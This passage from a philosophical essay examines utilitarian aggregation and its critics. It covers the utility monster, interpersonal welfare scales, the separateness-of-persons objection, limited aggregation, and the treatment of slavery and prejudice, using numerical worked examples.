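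A multiplier for capacity, which Sen's example also has, is not hierarchical in itself, but it affects the sum in the same way as a welfare weight. Halving k for a group has the same effect on the division of resources as counting the group's welfare at half its value. An official can therefore claim to count everyone equally while discounting a group's welfare by underrating its capacity.

### The utility monster

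The philosopher Robert Nozick took the same reasoning to its limit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a utility monster, a being that gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Total utilitarianism then seems to require everyone else to give up everything to it.

Diminishing marginal utility limits this effect but does not prevent it. Suppose that there are 100,000 units to divide, and that 1,000 ordinary people each get utility √x from x units while a utility monster gets 100√x. Total utility is highest when the monster receives about 90,900 units and each ordinary person receives about 9. If the monster's utility is 1,000√x, each ordinary person receives about 0.1. This reverses the running example, because one individual gains at the expense of a thousand. Being larger protects a group only if the difference in benefit per person is not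 too large.

Parfit replied that nobody can really imagine a being with millions of times as much utility as a very well-off person, so intuitions about the monster are a poor guide. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have since argued that digital minds might turn resources into happiness much more efficiently than people do. Parfit's reply does not help with Sen's example, where the difference is only twofold and easy to imagine.

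Rules that favour the worst off have a similar problem. Under maximin, a miserable being could absorb nearly all of a society's resources while gaining almost nothing from each unit. Gilardone quotes Sen's 1977 complaint that one person's interest may go against everyone else's, "perhaps a billion of them".

### Equal shares under ignorance

Edgeworth's article is a good reason to distrust claims about who benefits more. He had no measurements of happiness by class or sex, and he belonged to the groups he ranked highest. An official can respond by assuming that everyone has the same capacity for happiness, as Bentham did. The economist Abba Lerner showed in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that this assumption is unnecessary, because even if capacities differ, equal shares give the highest expected total when the official has no idea who has which capacity.

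Suppose an official knows that one of the two people in Sen's example has utility √x and the other 2√x, but thinks each is equally likely to be the one who benefits more. Equal shares produce a total of 21.2 either way. A split of 80 and 20 produces 22.4 if the larger share goes to the right person and 17.9 if it goes to the wrong one, an average of 20.1. Because of diminishing marginal utility, a wrong guess lowers the total by more than a right guess raises it. From the official's point of view, each person has an expected utility of 1.5√x, so equal shares give the highest expected total.

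Lerner's case for an equal split depends on the official having no idea which person benefits more. An official who is 60% sure should split the income about 57 to 43, although this raises the expected total by only about 0.2% over an equal split. At 90%, the best split is about 75 to 25. The 80 to 20 split is better than equality only if the official is at least 74% sure. Lerner's argument is therefore a good defence against prejudice, where confidence exceeds the evidence, but it does little for a disabled person whose lower benefit the official can observe.

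The argument for equal shares also assumes that comparisons between people are meaningful even when nobody can make them. The economist William Stanley Jevons rejected this assumption because he held that every mind is "inscrutable to every other mind". If he was right, people's welfare cannot be added into a total that equal shares could maximise.

### How the scale decides who benefits more

*Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) reviews several ways of putting different people's utilities on a common scale. Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest improvement a person can notice as one unit of utility for everyone, which favours people who notice finer differences. Other researchers take survey answers about happiness as direct measures of utility, which works only if different people mean the same thing by the same answer.

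0–1 normalisation rescales each person's utility so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. In Sen's example, the worst option for each person is an income of 0 and the best is 100, so the disabled person's original utility runs from 0 to 10 and the other person's from 0 to 20. Dividing by 10 and by 20 turns both functions into √x/10, and equal incomes now give the highest total. But this also removes the disabled person's disadvantage from the figures. Both people score 0.71 at an income of 50, so nothing in their scores supports giving the disabled person extra help.

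Critics, including the economist Kenneth Arrow, object that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a new option would give the pleasure-wizard a utility of 40 on the original scale and leave the disabled person's best and worst options unchanged. The wizard's normalised utility from income falls to √x/20, and the disabled person now counts as benefiting twice as much from the same income. The best division of the 100 units becomes 80 for the disabled person and 20 for the wizard, even if the official never chooses the new option.

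Fleurbaey and Zuber propose to make everyone's marginal utility equal at the poverty line. More risk-averse people then have priority over less risk-averse people with the same income if that income is below the line, and lower priority if it is above. Suppose the line is at 25 units, one person's utility follows the square root of income, and a more cautious person's follows its logarithm. With 32 units to divide, the cautious person gets about 18 and the other about 14. With 100 units, the cautious person gets 39 and the other gets 61.

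If everyone is averse to risk, this scale also gives anyone below the poverty line priority over anyone above it. Fleurbaey and Zuber defend the scale partly on the ground that this priority is fair. The scale therefore builds in a judgement about who should come first, but the utilitarian sum was supposed to derive that judgement from facts about welfare.

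## The objection that persons are separate

Some critics think it is wrong to add up different people's gains and losses, even when welfare is measured accurately. Many argue that utilitarianism overlooks the separateness of persons, meaning that each person has only one life and a benefit to someone else does not make up for a loss in it. Rawls gives the best-known version of this objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971).

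### From one life to a society

In the book's opening chapter, *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls starts from the widely accepted idea that a person may accept a loss now for a larger gain later, at least when the choice affects nobody else. Suppose someone expects ten years at a welfare of 50 and could instead have one year at 10 and nine years at 56. The total would rise from 500 to 514, so accepting the bad year would be reasonable. The proportions match those of the running example, with years in place of people.

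Rawls thinks the most natural route to utilitarianism is to extend this reasoning to society. Just as a person's welfare is made up of satisfactions at different moments, society's welfare is made up of the satisfactions of its members. If one person may balance a bad year against good ones, society may balance one person's loss against other people's gains. Utilitarians took this step by imagining an impartial spectator who sympathises with everyone and experiences their desires as the spectator's own. The spectator seeks the greatest overall satisfaction, as a single person would.

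Rawls objects that this merges many people into one. He concludes that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The person who accepts the bad year also lives through the nine good ones, but the 100 people at 10 get none of the majority's gains. Rawls adds that the right principle for regulating something depends on what kind of thing it is. A society consists of distinct people with separate aims, so we have no reason to expect the rule for a single life to suit it.

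This undermines one argument for utilitarianism, and Rawls admits that there are others. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, for example, does not depend on a spectator. Rawls also concedes that people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society might still choose the principle of utility, although he later argues that they would not. In his 1977 lecture *The Justification of Equality*, Nagel doubts that the diagnosis settles much. Someone can believe that more good is better than less without basing that belief on a comparison of society to a person. Showing that the comparison fails also does not establish how to combine people's interests instead.

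### Rights and acceptability to each person

Nozick used the separateness of persons to defend individual rights. In a passage that Essential Scholars (2022) quotes, he denied that any "social entity" undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, because there are only individual people with their own lives. Sacrificing one of them for others "uses him and benefits the others". Nozick concluded that rights are side constraints, limits on what anyone may do to a person however much good it would produce. These limits bind a large group as much as they bind each of its members.

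The implication for the running example depends on how the minority comes to be at 10. If the government takes the minority's property to benefit the majority, the uneven policy violates rights. But if the minority is already at 10 through nobody's wrongdoing, and the even policy would tax the majority to help them, Nozick's constraints protect the majority. Rawls and Nozick both start from the separateness of persons but reach opposite conclusions about redistribution, so that premise alone cannot establish that the even policy is better.

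Nagel's version is about what each person could accept. T. M. Scanlon had found a similar idea in Rawls. In *Rawls' Theory of Justice* (1973), he explained that social institutions are just only if one can defend them to each member by their contribution to that member's own good. Nagel points out that when interests conflict, no outcome will be fully acceptable to everyone. He suggests looking at each outcome from each person's point of view and choosing the one that is least unacceptable to the person with the most reason to object to it.

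This method is called pairwise comparison because it compares one individual's complaint with another's and never adds complaints together. The strongest complaint against the even policy comes from a majority member who misses a gain of 6, while the strongest against the uneven policy comes from a minority member who loses 40. The even policy is better on this test, and it would still be better if 900 million people stood to gain 6.

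The minority has the larger loss and would be worse off, so the example does not show which of the two matters. Nagel separates them by imagining a parent with two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. Moving to a city would give the second child special treatment and schooling, but moving to a suburb would benefit the first child considerably more than the city would benefit the second. Nagel thinks helping the second child is nonetheless more urgent, although other considerations may outweigh this. Adding another healthy child who would prefer the suburb does not make the second child's need less urgent.

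### Losses without compensation

*The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) distinguishes three complaints that critics make under this heading. One is that the people who lose get no compensation. The others are that utilitarianism treats people as interchangeable and that it allows small benefits to many people to outweigh a large loss to one.

A benefit to one person cannot compensate another for a burden, as the objection claims, because compensation requires that the same person bear the burden and get the benefit. Parfit (1973) accepts this in *Later selves and moral principles*, but denies that it prevents the benefit from morally outweighing the burden. Saying that the benefit outweighs the burden means only that it is right to provide the benefit even though the burden remains.

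Nearly everyone accepts some trade-offs of this kind. Chappell and Meissner quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who observe that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need accepts that a benefit to one person can justify a loss to another. They also cite the philosopher David Brink, who remarks that Rawls's own theory often requires uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy. If the even policy replaced the uneven one, each member of the majority would lose 6, and nobody would compensate them either. If a lack of compensation were enough to rule out a policy, it would rule out a change in either direction.

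Nagel (1981) replies in *Libertarianism Without Foundations* that weighing one person's loss against another's gain requires only the common belief that, for example, it is worse for ten people to suffer a harm than for one person to suffer a similar harm. It does not require Nozick's social entity. This reply is convincing against the claim that benefits to others can never outweigh a loss to one person. But someone who accepts a tax of 6 on each of 900 people can still object to a loss of 40 for each of 100.

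### Parfit's argument from personal identity

Parfit also offered a different explanation of why utilitarians pay so little attention to the boundaries between lives. On what he calls the Simple View, being the same person over time is a deep fact beyond any continuity of body and mind. On the Complex View, it consists only of these continuities, some of which, such as links of memory and character, weaken over the years.

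He imagines a child who could undergo some hardship, either for the child's own greater benefit in adult life or for a similar benefit to someone else. Most people think the hardship is easier to justify if the child will benefit. On the Complex View, the child's connection to the later adult is less deep than we tend to assume, so it may matter less that the benefit goes to "the same person". The difference between one life and several would then matter less too.

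Parfit recognises that accepting the Complex View could have either of two effects. People might demand fairness between the stages of a single life, so that it would be unfair to burden a child for the sake of the adult it will become. Or they might give less weight to fairness between people. He thinks that the second effect is better supported, and that the overall result favours utilitarianism. On this account, utilitarians think of each person as less unified than most of us believe, rather than merging separate people into one. Parfit says that the Complex View makes their position more plausible, not that it entails it.

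Nagel replies that a concern for distribution does not depend on identity over time. It needs only a distinction between people at a given moment, which the Complex View leaves in place. This is a good reply in the running example, where 100 people are at 10 and 900 others are at 56. However loosely each of the 100 is connected to their own future, they are not the people at 56. Parfit's argument does more to weaken the claim that one life is a special case than to show that losses to one person and gains to another belong in the same sum. *Disintegrated persons and distributive principles* (Shoemaker, 2002) explores a moderate version of the view that emphasises psychological connectedness, which can hold to different degrees between distinct people as well as within one life.

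### Whether utilitarians treat people as interchangeable

Singer has described a view on which sentient beings are like receptacles of something valuable, so that breaking one does not matter if its contents can go into another. Chappell and Meissner illustrate the problem with this view through Connie, who has enough antivenom for only one of two poisoned people. She realises that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Something is wrong with her attitude even if either choice would be permissible.

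Chappell replies that a utilitarian can value each person's welfare separately. One person's happiness and another's are then distinct goods of equal importance, and Connie should feel torn over which person to save, because each gives her a reason that saving the other does not satisfy. Two goods can be compared even if neither can replace the other. For example, someone who loves each painting in a collection might use one to smother a fire that threatens five others, and still regret losing it.

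*Separate people have independent value*, an online essay from 2025, draws the opposite conclusion from the separateness of persons. It argues that if each person matters independently, the torture and death of five people must be five times as bad as that of one, other things being equal, and that only theories that add up harms fully respect this.

The reply shows that adding up welfare does not commit anyone to Connie's indifference. An official who adopts the uneven policy can regret each minority member's loss of 40 for that person's own sake. But this regret does not change the policy, and the minority is still at 10. The reply therefore does not answer critics who object to what happens to the minority rather than to the official's attitude.

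### The transmitter room

The complaint about small benefits concerns the sum itself. In Scanlon's standard example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a man called Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. In the passage as Bertram (2006) quotes it in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm, his hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To rescue him, the station would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if the station waits.

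Suppose that the hour of pain lowers Jones's welfare by 40 units, and that missing fifteen minutes of the match lowers each viewer's by 0.001. The viewers' combined loss is greater if there are more than 40,000 of them, and a World Cup match has many more. Scanlon thinks that the station should rescue Jones at once however many people are watching. In his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it would be one that somebody could reasonably reject, and people must base their objections on how the principle would affect them individually. No viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's. Bertram, with some irony, doubts that everyone would share the intuition that Jones should be rescued at once.

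According to Chappell and Meissner, Parfit suggested instead that Jones has priority because he is much worse off than the viewers. To test this against Scanlon's view, Chappell and Meissner consider small benefits that go to the people who are worst off. Five more years of life for each of a million children with cancer seem clearly more important than fifty more years for one adult, although the adult's individual claim is larger. Adding up benefits with extra weight for the worse off could favor both Jones over the viewers and the children over the adult. Brink (1993) likewise argues that a form of utilitarianism that gives priority to the worse off is compatible with the separateness of persons.

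A large enough audience can still outweigh any finite priority. If Jones's pain counted a thousand times as much as the viewers' pleasure, it would take more than 40 million viewers to outweigh it. Some utilitarians accept this and blame the remaining discomfort on people's difficulty in grasping large numbers, since a million and a billion feel much the same. That reasonably explains why intuition does not change between a million viewers and a billion. It is less convincing for a stadium of 50,000 people, a crowd many of us have seen, which is already large enough to outweigh Jones's pain if his pain gets no extra weight.

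Parfit also argued against ignoring small benefits altogether. Under one principle that ignores them, we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of others another minute each. If a community of just over a million people faces this choice once for each member, following the principle every time gives everyone an extra year. Always choosing the minutes gives everyone about two extra years, since a year is about half a million minutes. The principle therefore makes everyone worse off. Its defenders can say that it was meant for a single choice. Chappell and Meissner answer that the value of giving everyone a minute does not depend on how many other times we do it, so the minutes must also be worth more than the year in a single choice. But this assumes that the value of a choice does not depend on who benefits from the others. In the repeated case, each person's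 minutes add up within one life, unlike the viewers' small pleasures.

### Whether the numbers count

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek rejects the appeal to numbers even when every individual loss is equally large. He imagines having a drug that could save either one person, David, who needs all of it, or five others who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, on the grounds that five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks for whom they are worse. David would lose as much as any of the others, and the deaths of the other four would not add to what any one of the five loses. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would flip a coin to give each an even chance of survival, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

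Taurek argues that many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine that anyone suffers, so he sees no reason to ask one person to suffer greatly to spare a crowd from headaches. He would add up the value of objects threatened by fire, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat people this way, because he cares about a person's loss only as a loss to that person.

Part of Taurek's argument relies on what people may do for themselves. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructs it with a choice between saving one stranger's life and another's arm. Taurek says that the owner of the arm would be permitted to save it, and that what we ought to do must be the same as what the owner ought to do, so we cannot be required to save the life. The second premise is the weak point, because many people think we may give our own losses extra weight without thinking that bystanders must be free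 to do the same.

*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's view also leads to inconsistent choices. In a simple case, someone who follows Taurek is indifferent between saving Ann and saving Bob, and also between saving Ann and saving both Bob and Carol. Yet nobody should be indifferent between saving Bob alone and saving both Bob and Carol. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, point out that Taurek's position is weaker than the rule critics often attribute to him, which requires giving everyone the greatest equal chance of rescue.

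Taurek's view also does little to help the minority in the running example. He says he isn't arguing that we must spare the person with the greatest pain. He would deny that their greater number gives the 900 a stronger case, but his view doesn't require an official to choose the even policy. Pairwise comparison does require it, because it always favours the strongest individual complaint.

Pairwise comparison has a problem too, because it ignores how many people bear each loss. If one person would lose 40 and a million others would each lose 39, it favors the one. When all the losses are equal, as with Taurek's drug, it produces a tie. Nagel himself could not believe that numbers are irrelevant when the choice is between severe hardship for some and less severe but still substantial hardship for many more. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, calls this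 still one of the most vexing problems for such theories, and quotes Scanlon's later remark that he had been "under no illusion" about having solved it.

### Limited aggregation

Many people want numbers to count only in some cases. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, illustrates this by comparing saving one person from death first with saving many people from paralysis, then with saving many from a mild headache. On the view he calls limited aggregation, enough cases of paralysis outweigh the death, but no number of headaches does. Scanlon explained the difference by saying that paralysis is serious enough to be "relevant" to death and a headache is not.

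The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has turned this into a rule, which Tomlin sets out. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

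In the running example, the result depends on where the threshold lies. Leaving aside who is worse off, a claim to a gain of 6 is 15% as strong as a claim against a loss of 40. If a claim must be at least a fifth as strong as its strongest competitor to be relevant, the majority's claims are irrelevant and the even policy is right however many people would gain. If a tenth is enough, the majority's claims are relevant and together outweigh the minority's, unless the minority's claims get enough extra weight because the minority is worse off. Few people would have a firm view about whether a gain of 6 is relevant when someone else stands to lose 40, though most have one about headaches and death.

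The philosopher Alastair Norcross, who defends full aggregation, argued in the late 1990s that no such threshold can hold. For any harm, he suggested, there is a slightly milder one that is worse overall if enough people suffer it. One death is less bad than some number of severe mutilations, each mutilation is less bad than some number of slightly milder injuries, and so on down to headaches. If ten steps separate death from a headache and each requires ten times as many people, ten billion headaches are worse than one death. To avoid this conclusion, a critic must either find a step at which no number of the milder harms is worse than the more severe one, or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next.

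Norcross also appealed to everyday risks. Most people think it is reasonable to drive to a shop for headache tablets, despite the small risk of death. If the risk is one in ten million and 100 million people make such a trip, about ten will die so that the others can get rid of a headache. Societies likewise allow speeds that lead to more deaths because slower travel would be inconvenient. A critic can answer that each driver accepts the risk for their own benefit, so the trip can be justified to each of them beforehand. This answer works less well for speed limits, since people who never drive share the danger and get less of the benefit. The answer also means that the comparison gives little support to the uneven policy, because the 100 people know in advance that they will lose under it.

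Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, distinguishes adding up harms and benefits to decide which outcome is better from letting such sums determine what we ought to do. A critic of aggregation may reject either. The distinction matters to the charge that limited aggregation is inconsistent. Suppose, as Tomlin does, that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, and that mild impairments are irrelevant to death.

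| Whom we can save | Whom limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|
| 1 person from death, or 10 from severe impairment | The 10 |
| 10 from severe impairment, or 100 from mild impairment | The 100 |
| 1 person from death, or 100 from mild impairment | The 1 |
| Any one of these three groups | The 10 |

The first three rows form a circle. The last row is also strange, because adding the option of saving the dying person changes the choice from the 100 to the 10, even though that person dies anyway. If the rule ranks outcomes, the circle means that "better than" is not transitive, which is a serious problem. Tomlin thinks the circle is much less serious for a rule about whom to save, because what we ought to choose can reasonably depend on who is competing with whom. He finds the replies of Voorhoeve and others to this objection convincing.

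His own objection arises when the people in each group have claims of different strengths. Suppose that we can save one person from death or ten from severe impairment, and that the ten have the better case. If we then add ten people with mild impairments to each side, these identical additions should cancel out. But suppose we compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side. The mild impairments on the dying person's side then count, because they compete with severe impairments. Those on the other side compete with death and do not count, so the additions could reverse the decision.

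Comparing every claim with the strongest claim on either side avoids that result but creates another problem. A hundred people with mild impairments outweigh ten with severe ones, but if a dying person joins the hundred, the mild impairments no longer count and the ten outweigh the dying person. The hundred then lose because someone with a stronger claim joined them. Van Gils concludes that any version of the view works only when no more than two groups compete, and urges Scanlon's followers to give up the intuition about the World Cup for a rule they can apply more widely. Real policies nearly always affect many people to different degrees, so these problems would seriously hinder an official trying to use limited aggregation.

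### What group membership adds

In all these views, the complaint against the uneven policy belongs to individuals. Each of the 100 people loses 40, and each person's complaint is equally strong whether they are strangers or share a language, a religion or an ancestry. The total is also the same in both cases. Yet many people would find the policy worse if the losers were an ethnic minority, and there are several possible reasons.

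Members of a social group are likely to lose repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 people each start with 50 units of welfare, and a government adopts ten measures, each of which takes 4 units from each of 100 people and gives 0.6 to each of the other 900. If the same 100 people lose every time, they end up at 10 and everyone else at 56. If a different 100 lose each time, each person loses 4 once and gains 0.6 nine times, so everyone ends up at 51.4. Total welfare is 51,400 either way.

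Pairwise comparison would reject each of the ten measures if applied to them separately, since a loss of 4 is larger than a gain of 0.6. This would be a mistake when the losses rotate, because everyone would miss a net gain of 1.4. Nagel says that the claims to compare are those of whole lives, and on that basis the rotating measures are acceptable and the others are not. An official therefore needs to know whether the people who lose from one measure also lost from the last. Shared characteristics that affect how people fare under many policies make repeated losses for the same people much more likely. Rawls similarly concentrates on a society's main institutions because the inequalities they create between starting places in life are pervasive and affect people's chances from the beginning.

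Group membership can also make it predictable who will lose. Everyone had a reason to accept a lottery over who would be among the 100 only because nobody knew the result in advance. If a policy harms speakers of a particular language, they know beforehand that they have no such reason. The same would be true of a single person named in the policy, so the important fact here is advance knowledge, which group membership often provides.

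Losses may be harder to bear when they are concentrated in the same families and neighbourhoods. Someone who loses income can ask relatives for help if most of them have gained, but relatives who have lost as much may be unable to help. An official who estimates each loss separately may therefore put the minority's welfare at 20 when the correct figure is 10. This gives a utilitarian reason to correct the figures but not to stop adding them.

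Status is harder to classify. Nagel notes that large economic differences produce distinctions in social standing, which people may inherit and which can damage the self-respect of those at the bottom. The 10 already includes this damage. But a member of the minority might also object to having a lower standing than others, whether or not it makes their life go worse. That objection is incompatible with welfarism, the claim that only welfare matters, so it would remain even if the figures were corrected.

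## Slavery and prejudice as test cases

The running example does not specify where the majority's gain comes from. Under slavery, or when a majority shuts out people it dislikes, the gain comes from the oppression itself. Some critics object to counting such a gain at all, even when the losses outweigh it.

### Rawls on the slaveholder's gain

Rawls raised this objection in his 1958 article *Justice as Fairness*, which has the same title as his later chapter. He observes that utilitarians can argue that slavery is unjust because the slaveholders' advantages do not make up for the harm to the slaves and to a society with an inefficient system of labour. Rawls objects to the kind of argument that utilitarianism allows against slavery, but he does not accuse the classical utilitarians of approving of it.

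Suppose that 100 slaves each lose 60 units of welfare and 100 slaveholders each gain 20. Total welfare falls by 4,000, so a utilitarian opposes slavery. But the slaveholders' 2,000 units still offset a third of the slaves' loss. On the utilitarian view, slavery is less bad the more the slaveholders gain, and it would be better than no slavery if each of them gained more than 60. Rawls gives the 2,000 units "no weight at all", so he does not need to ask whether they outweigh the harm.

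Rawls's reason comes from a test for just institutions. He imagines people who want to settle complaints about the institutions they share. Each proposes principles for judging complaints, knowing that they will bind everyone later, in circumstances nobody can foresee. A slaveholder would be no more willing than a slave to accept a principle that permits slavery, and so has no moral title to the gains. Rawls allows that a society may be excused for tolerating slavery for a time, for example if it has to dismantle it in stages, but never because slaveholders profit from it.

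He also anticipates the utilitarian reply that principles of justice are only generally correct. On this view, the everyday belief that slavery is always wrong is an error, but a useful one because it protects rules that usually do good.

### Hare's islands

The philosopher R. M. Hare gave a fuller answer of this kind in *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979). He imagined two neighbouring islands. In Juba, slavery is legal, but masters treat their slaves humanely. In Camaica, everyone is free but so poor that people regularly try to become slaves in Juba. If the slaves are better off than the free Camaicans, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer Camaica.

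Hare denied that real slavery is ever like this. He argued that, given human nature, masters with so much power would be unlikely to stay humane, and that owning people would gradually corrupt the masters' moral sense. He concluded that slavery is wrong because of the misery it produces, not because it violates a fundamental right.

Many people will still recoil from Juba. Hare could explain this with his distinction between two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as a ban on owning human beings, without calculating. At the critical level, they choose those principles by giving equal weight to the equal preferences of everyone affected. Someone who has learned the principles well will dislike Juban slavery even if it does no harm. In a reply to the philosopher J. L. Mackie in Frey's *Utility and Rights* (1984), Hare complains that many bad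 arguments against utilitarianism rest on contrived examples. People's intuitions may mislead them about such examples even if they work well in the actual world.

Hare's conclusion depends on facts. The online discussion *Slavery and Utilitarianism* quotes him as saying that utilitarianism, unlike some other theories, is "exposed to the facts", so a utilitarian has to study history to show that slavery is wrong. That history is complicated. Adam Smith believed that free labour was cheaper in the end than slave labour, but acknowledged that West Indian sugar plantations were generally much more profitable than any other cultivation known in Europe or America.

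Profit is not welfare, however, and slaves greatly outnumbered everyone else on the sugar islands. If 900 of an island's 1,000 people are slaves who each lose 40, each of the other 100 would have to gain more than 360 for total welfare to rise. But if a million sugar buyers abroad each gained 0.04, their total gain of 40,000 would exceed the slaves' loss of 36,000. Hare could reply that free workers can also grow sugar, so only the difference in price matters, and that 40 is far too low a figure for a life in slavery. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on estimates that few opponents of slavery have made.

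This dependence on facts helps in an argument with someone who finds slavery natural, because evidence of what slaves suffer adds more than an opposing intuition. But it does not explain well why most of us are more certain that slavery is wrong than we are of any calculation of total welfare. Hare can attribute this certainty to a good moral education, but many slaveholders were brought up to be equally certain that slavery was right. His reply also leaves Rawls's objection unanswered, since the slaveholder's gain still counts in slavery's favour even when the slaves' losses are larger.

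### Personal and external preferences

Prejudice is harder for Hare to dismiss as unrealistic. Suppose a town bars 100 members of a minority from its parks. Each of them loses 8 units of welfare, and each of the other 900 residents gains 1. The majority gains 900 units in total and the minority loses 800, so the exclusion raises total welfare by 100.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that some of the majority's 900 units should not count. Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, sets out the proposal in a critical essay, *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), which appears in Nino's collection *Rights* (1992). A personal preference is about what goods or liberties one has oneself, such as wanting more space in the park. An external preference is about what other people have, such as wanting the minority not to enjoy the park. Dworkin also treats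 a wish for segregated company as external when it depends on prejudice. If more than 100 of the 900 units come from external preferences, leaving these out makes the exclusion wrong.

Dworkin thinks including external preferences is a form of double counting and fails to treat people as equals. If swimmers want a pool and some non-swimmers want them to have one, the swimmers' wish gets extra support. In practice, nobody can reliably separate the personal and external preferences behind a vote. Dworkin would therefore protect as rights the liberties that external preferences are likely to defeat, such as freedom of speech and sexual freedom.

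Hart replies that there is no double counting. The swimmer and the non-swimmer have one preference each, and ignoring the non-swimmer's would count that person as less than one. He adds that the disinterested support of liberal heterosexuals, which Dworkin's rule would have discarded, may have decided the outcome when England relaxed its law against homosexual acts in 1967.

The same can happen in the parks. Suppose that 500 members of the majority gain 2 each from the extra space, while the other 400 lose 1 each out of sympathy for the minority. If everything counts, the gain of 1,000 is smaller than the combined loss of 1,200. If external preferences do not count, only the minority's own loss of 800 remains, and the exclusion goes ahead.

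Personal preferences can also be oppressive. If a white applicant wants a law school to reject black applicants only to improve his own chances, Dworkin classes that preference as personal and counts it. If the majority's 900 units all come from having more space, the exclusion still has the higher total. Hart concludes that some liberties are too important to depend on numbers, even if the count is fair. He also finds it odd that, on Dworkin's argument, people would have fewer rights as prejudice faded, because fewer liberties would need protection from it.

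### Whether a filtered sum is still utilitarian

Harsanyi excludes hostile preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, but does not exclude all preferences about other people. He bases utilitarian ethics on general goodwill, and holds that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of spite. Sympathy still counts, so Harsanyi avoids the problem with the 400 sympathisers.

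But Harsanyi's list of excluded preferences also includes resentment, and the minority may well resent being shut out. Suppose that half of the majority's 900 units come from malice and half of the minority's 800 from resentment. Removing only the malice leaves a gain of 450 against a loss of 800. Removing both leaves a gain of 450 against a loss of 400, so the total again favors exclusion. Harsanyi presumably did not mean to discard a victim's justified anger. But to distinguish that anger from spite, an official needs a view of what people are entitled to. The philosopher Leonard Nelson had argued that only legitimate interests deserve respect, but Harsanyi notes that Nelson gave no clear formal criterion for legitimacy. Harsanyi leaves the problem for another occasion.

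The economist Ng would ignore a person's concern for other people's welfare, whether altruistic or malicious, when it does not affect that person's own welfare. This fits more easily with a theory about welfare, because a preference that makes nobody's life better or worse does not belong in a total of how well lives go. But it protects the minority less, because if members of the majority enjoy the exclusion, their enjoyment is part of their own welfare and stays in the total.

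*Human Welfare*, a review of Sen and Williams's collection in the London Review of Books, asks how far one can stretch the definition of utilitarianism to allow for corrections such as Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences. Harsanyi still adds up numbers, so he keeps sum-ranking. But on his own account, what is good for people is ultimately what they would want if they were well informed and reasoned carefully, and he accepts that antisocial preferences can pass this test. Satisfying them is then good for the people who have them. By leaving that good out of the sum, he gives up welfarism, the claim that only welfare matters to the value of an outcome.

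Harsanyi's exclusion of malice also conflicts with his aggregation theorem. Suppose a spiteful man would enjoy hearing of a rival's misfortune, which has already happened, and telling him would affect nobody else. Telling him would be better for him and no worse for anyone, so by the Pareto principle it would be morally better. But if his spite does not count, telling him is not morally better. Harsanyi therefore cannot both exclude malice and rely on the Pareto principle without restriction. Rawls had predicted the difficulty in 1958, when he wrote that refusing to count unjust interests would change the "inspiration altogether" of utilitarianism. The result may be a better theory, but it protects the minority by judging which interests count before adding them up.

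### Rules, rights and the long run

Utilitarians can also count every preference and still defend minorities by arguing that secure rights raise the total in the long run. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that one person's attachment to an opinion is not equivalent to another's offence at it, just as an owner's wish to keep a purse is not equivalent to a thief's wish to take it. He defended liberty on the basis of utility, which he understood as people's permanent interests.

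*The Limits of Utilitarianism* (Miller and Williams, 1982) includes the philosopher David Lyons's account of how this can work. On his reading, Mill thinks an act is wrong if it breaks a rule that is worth enforcing through law, social disapproval or guilt, given the burdens of enforcement. An act is not wrong merely because another would have produced more happiness. Obligations of justice are those that correspond to somebody's right. An official could then be wrong to close the parks to the minority even if this particular exclusion raised the total.

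Harsanyi gives a more explicit argument. He favours rule utilitarianism, which requires people to follow the rules that would produce the most welfare if everyone knew about them. Breaking one promise does little damage to trust, but a known rule that allowed people to break promises whenever doing so did slightly more good would make every promise uncertain. The same applies to rights. Suppose the town has ten religious groups of 100 people each and will exclude any group whenever this raises total welfare. If fear of future exclusions lowers the welfare of each of the 1,000 residents by more than 0.1, the total loss exceeds the net gain of 100 from barring one group, and a firm rule against exclusion is better.

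This argument gives less protection to a single permanent minority. If the other 900 residents know that they will never be the target, only the 100 have anything to fear, and fear of further measures must lower the welfare of each by more than 1 to reverse the result. Prejudice that always falls on the same people is therefore easier to justify by total welfare than prejudice that could fall on anyone.

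Critics have long argued that rule utilitarianism collapses into judging each act by its own effects. If breaking a rule in some situation would do more good, a rule with an exception for that situation seems better, and one can keep adding exceptions until the rule forbids nothing useful. Harsanyi's requirement that everyone know the rules is a partial answer, because a known exception changes what people expect and may do more harm than good. This answer is weaker when the exception applies only to a small group and everyone else still feels safe.

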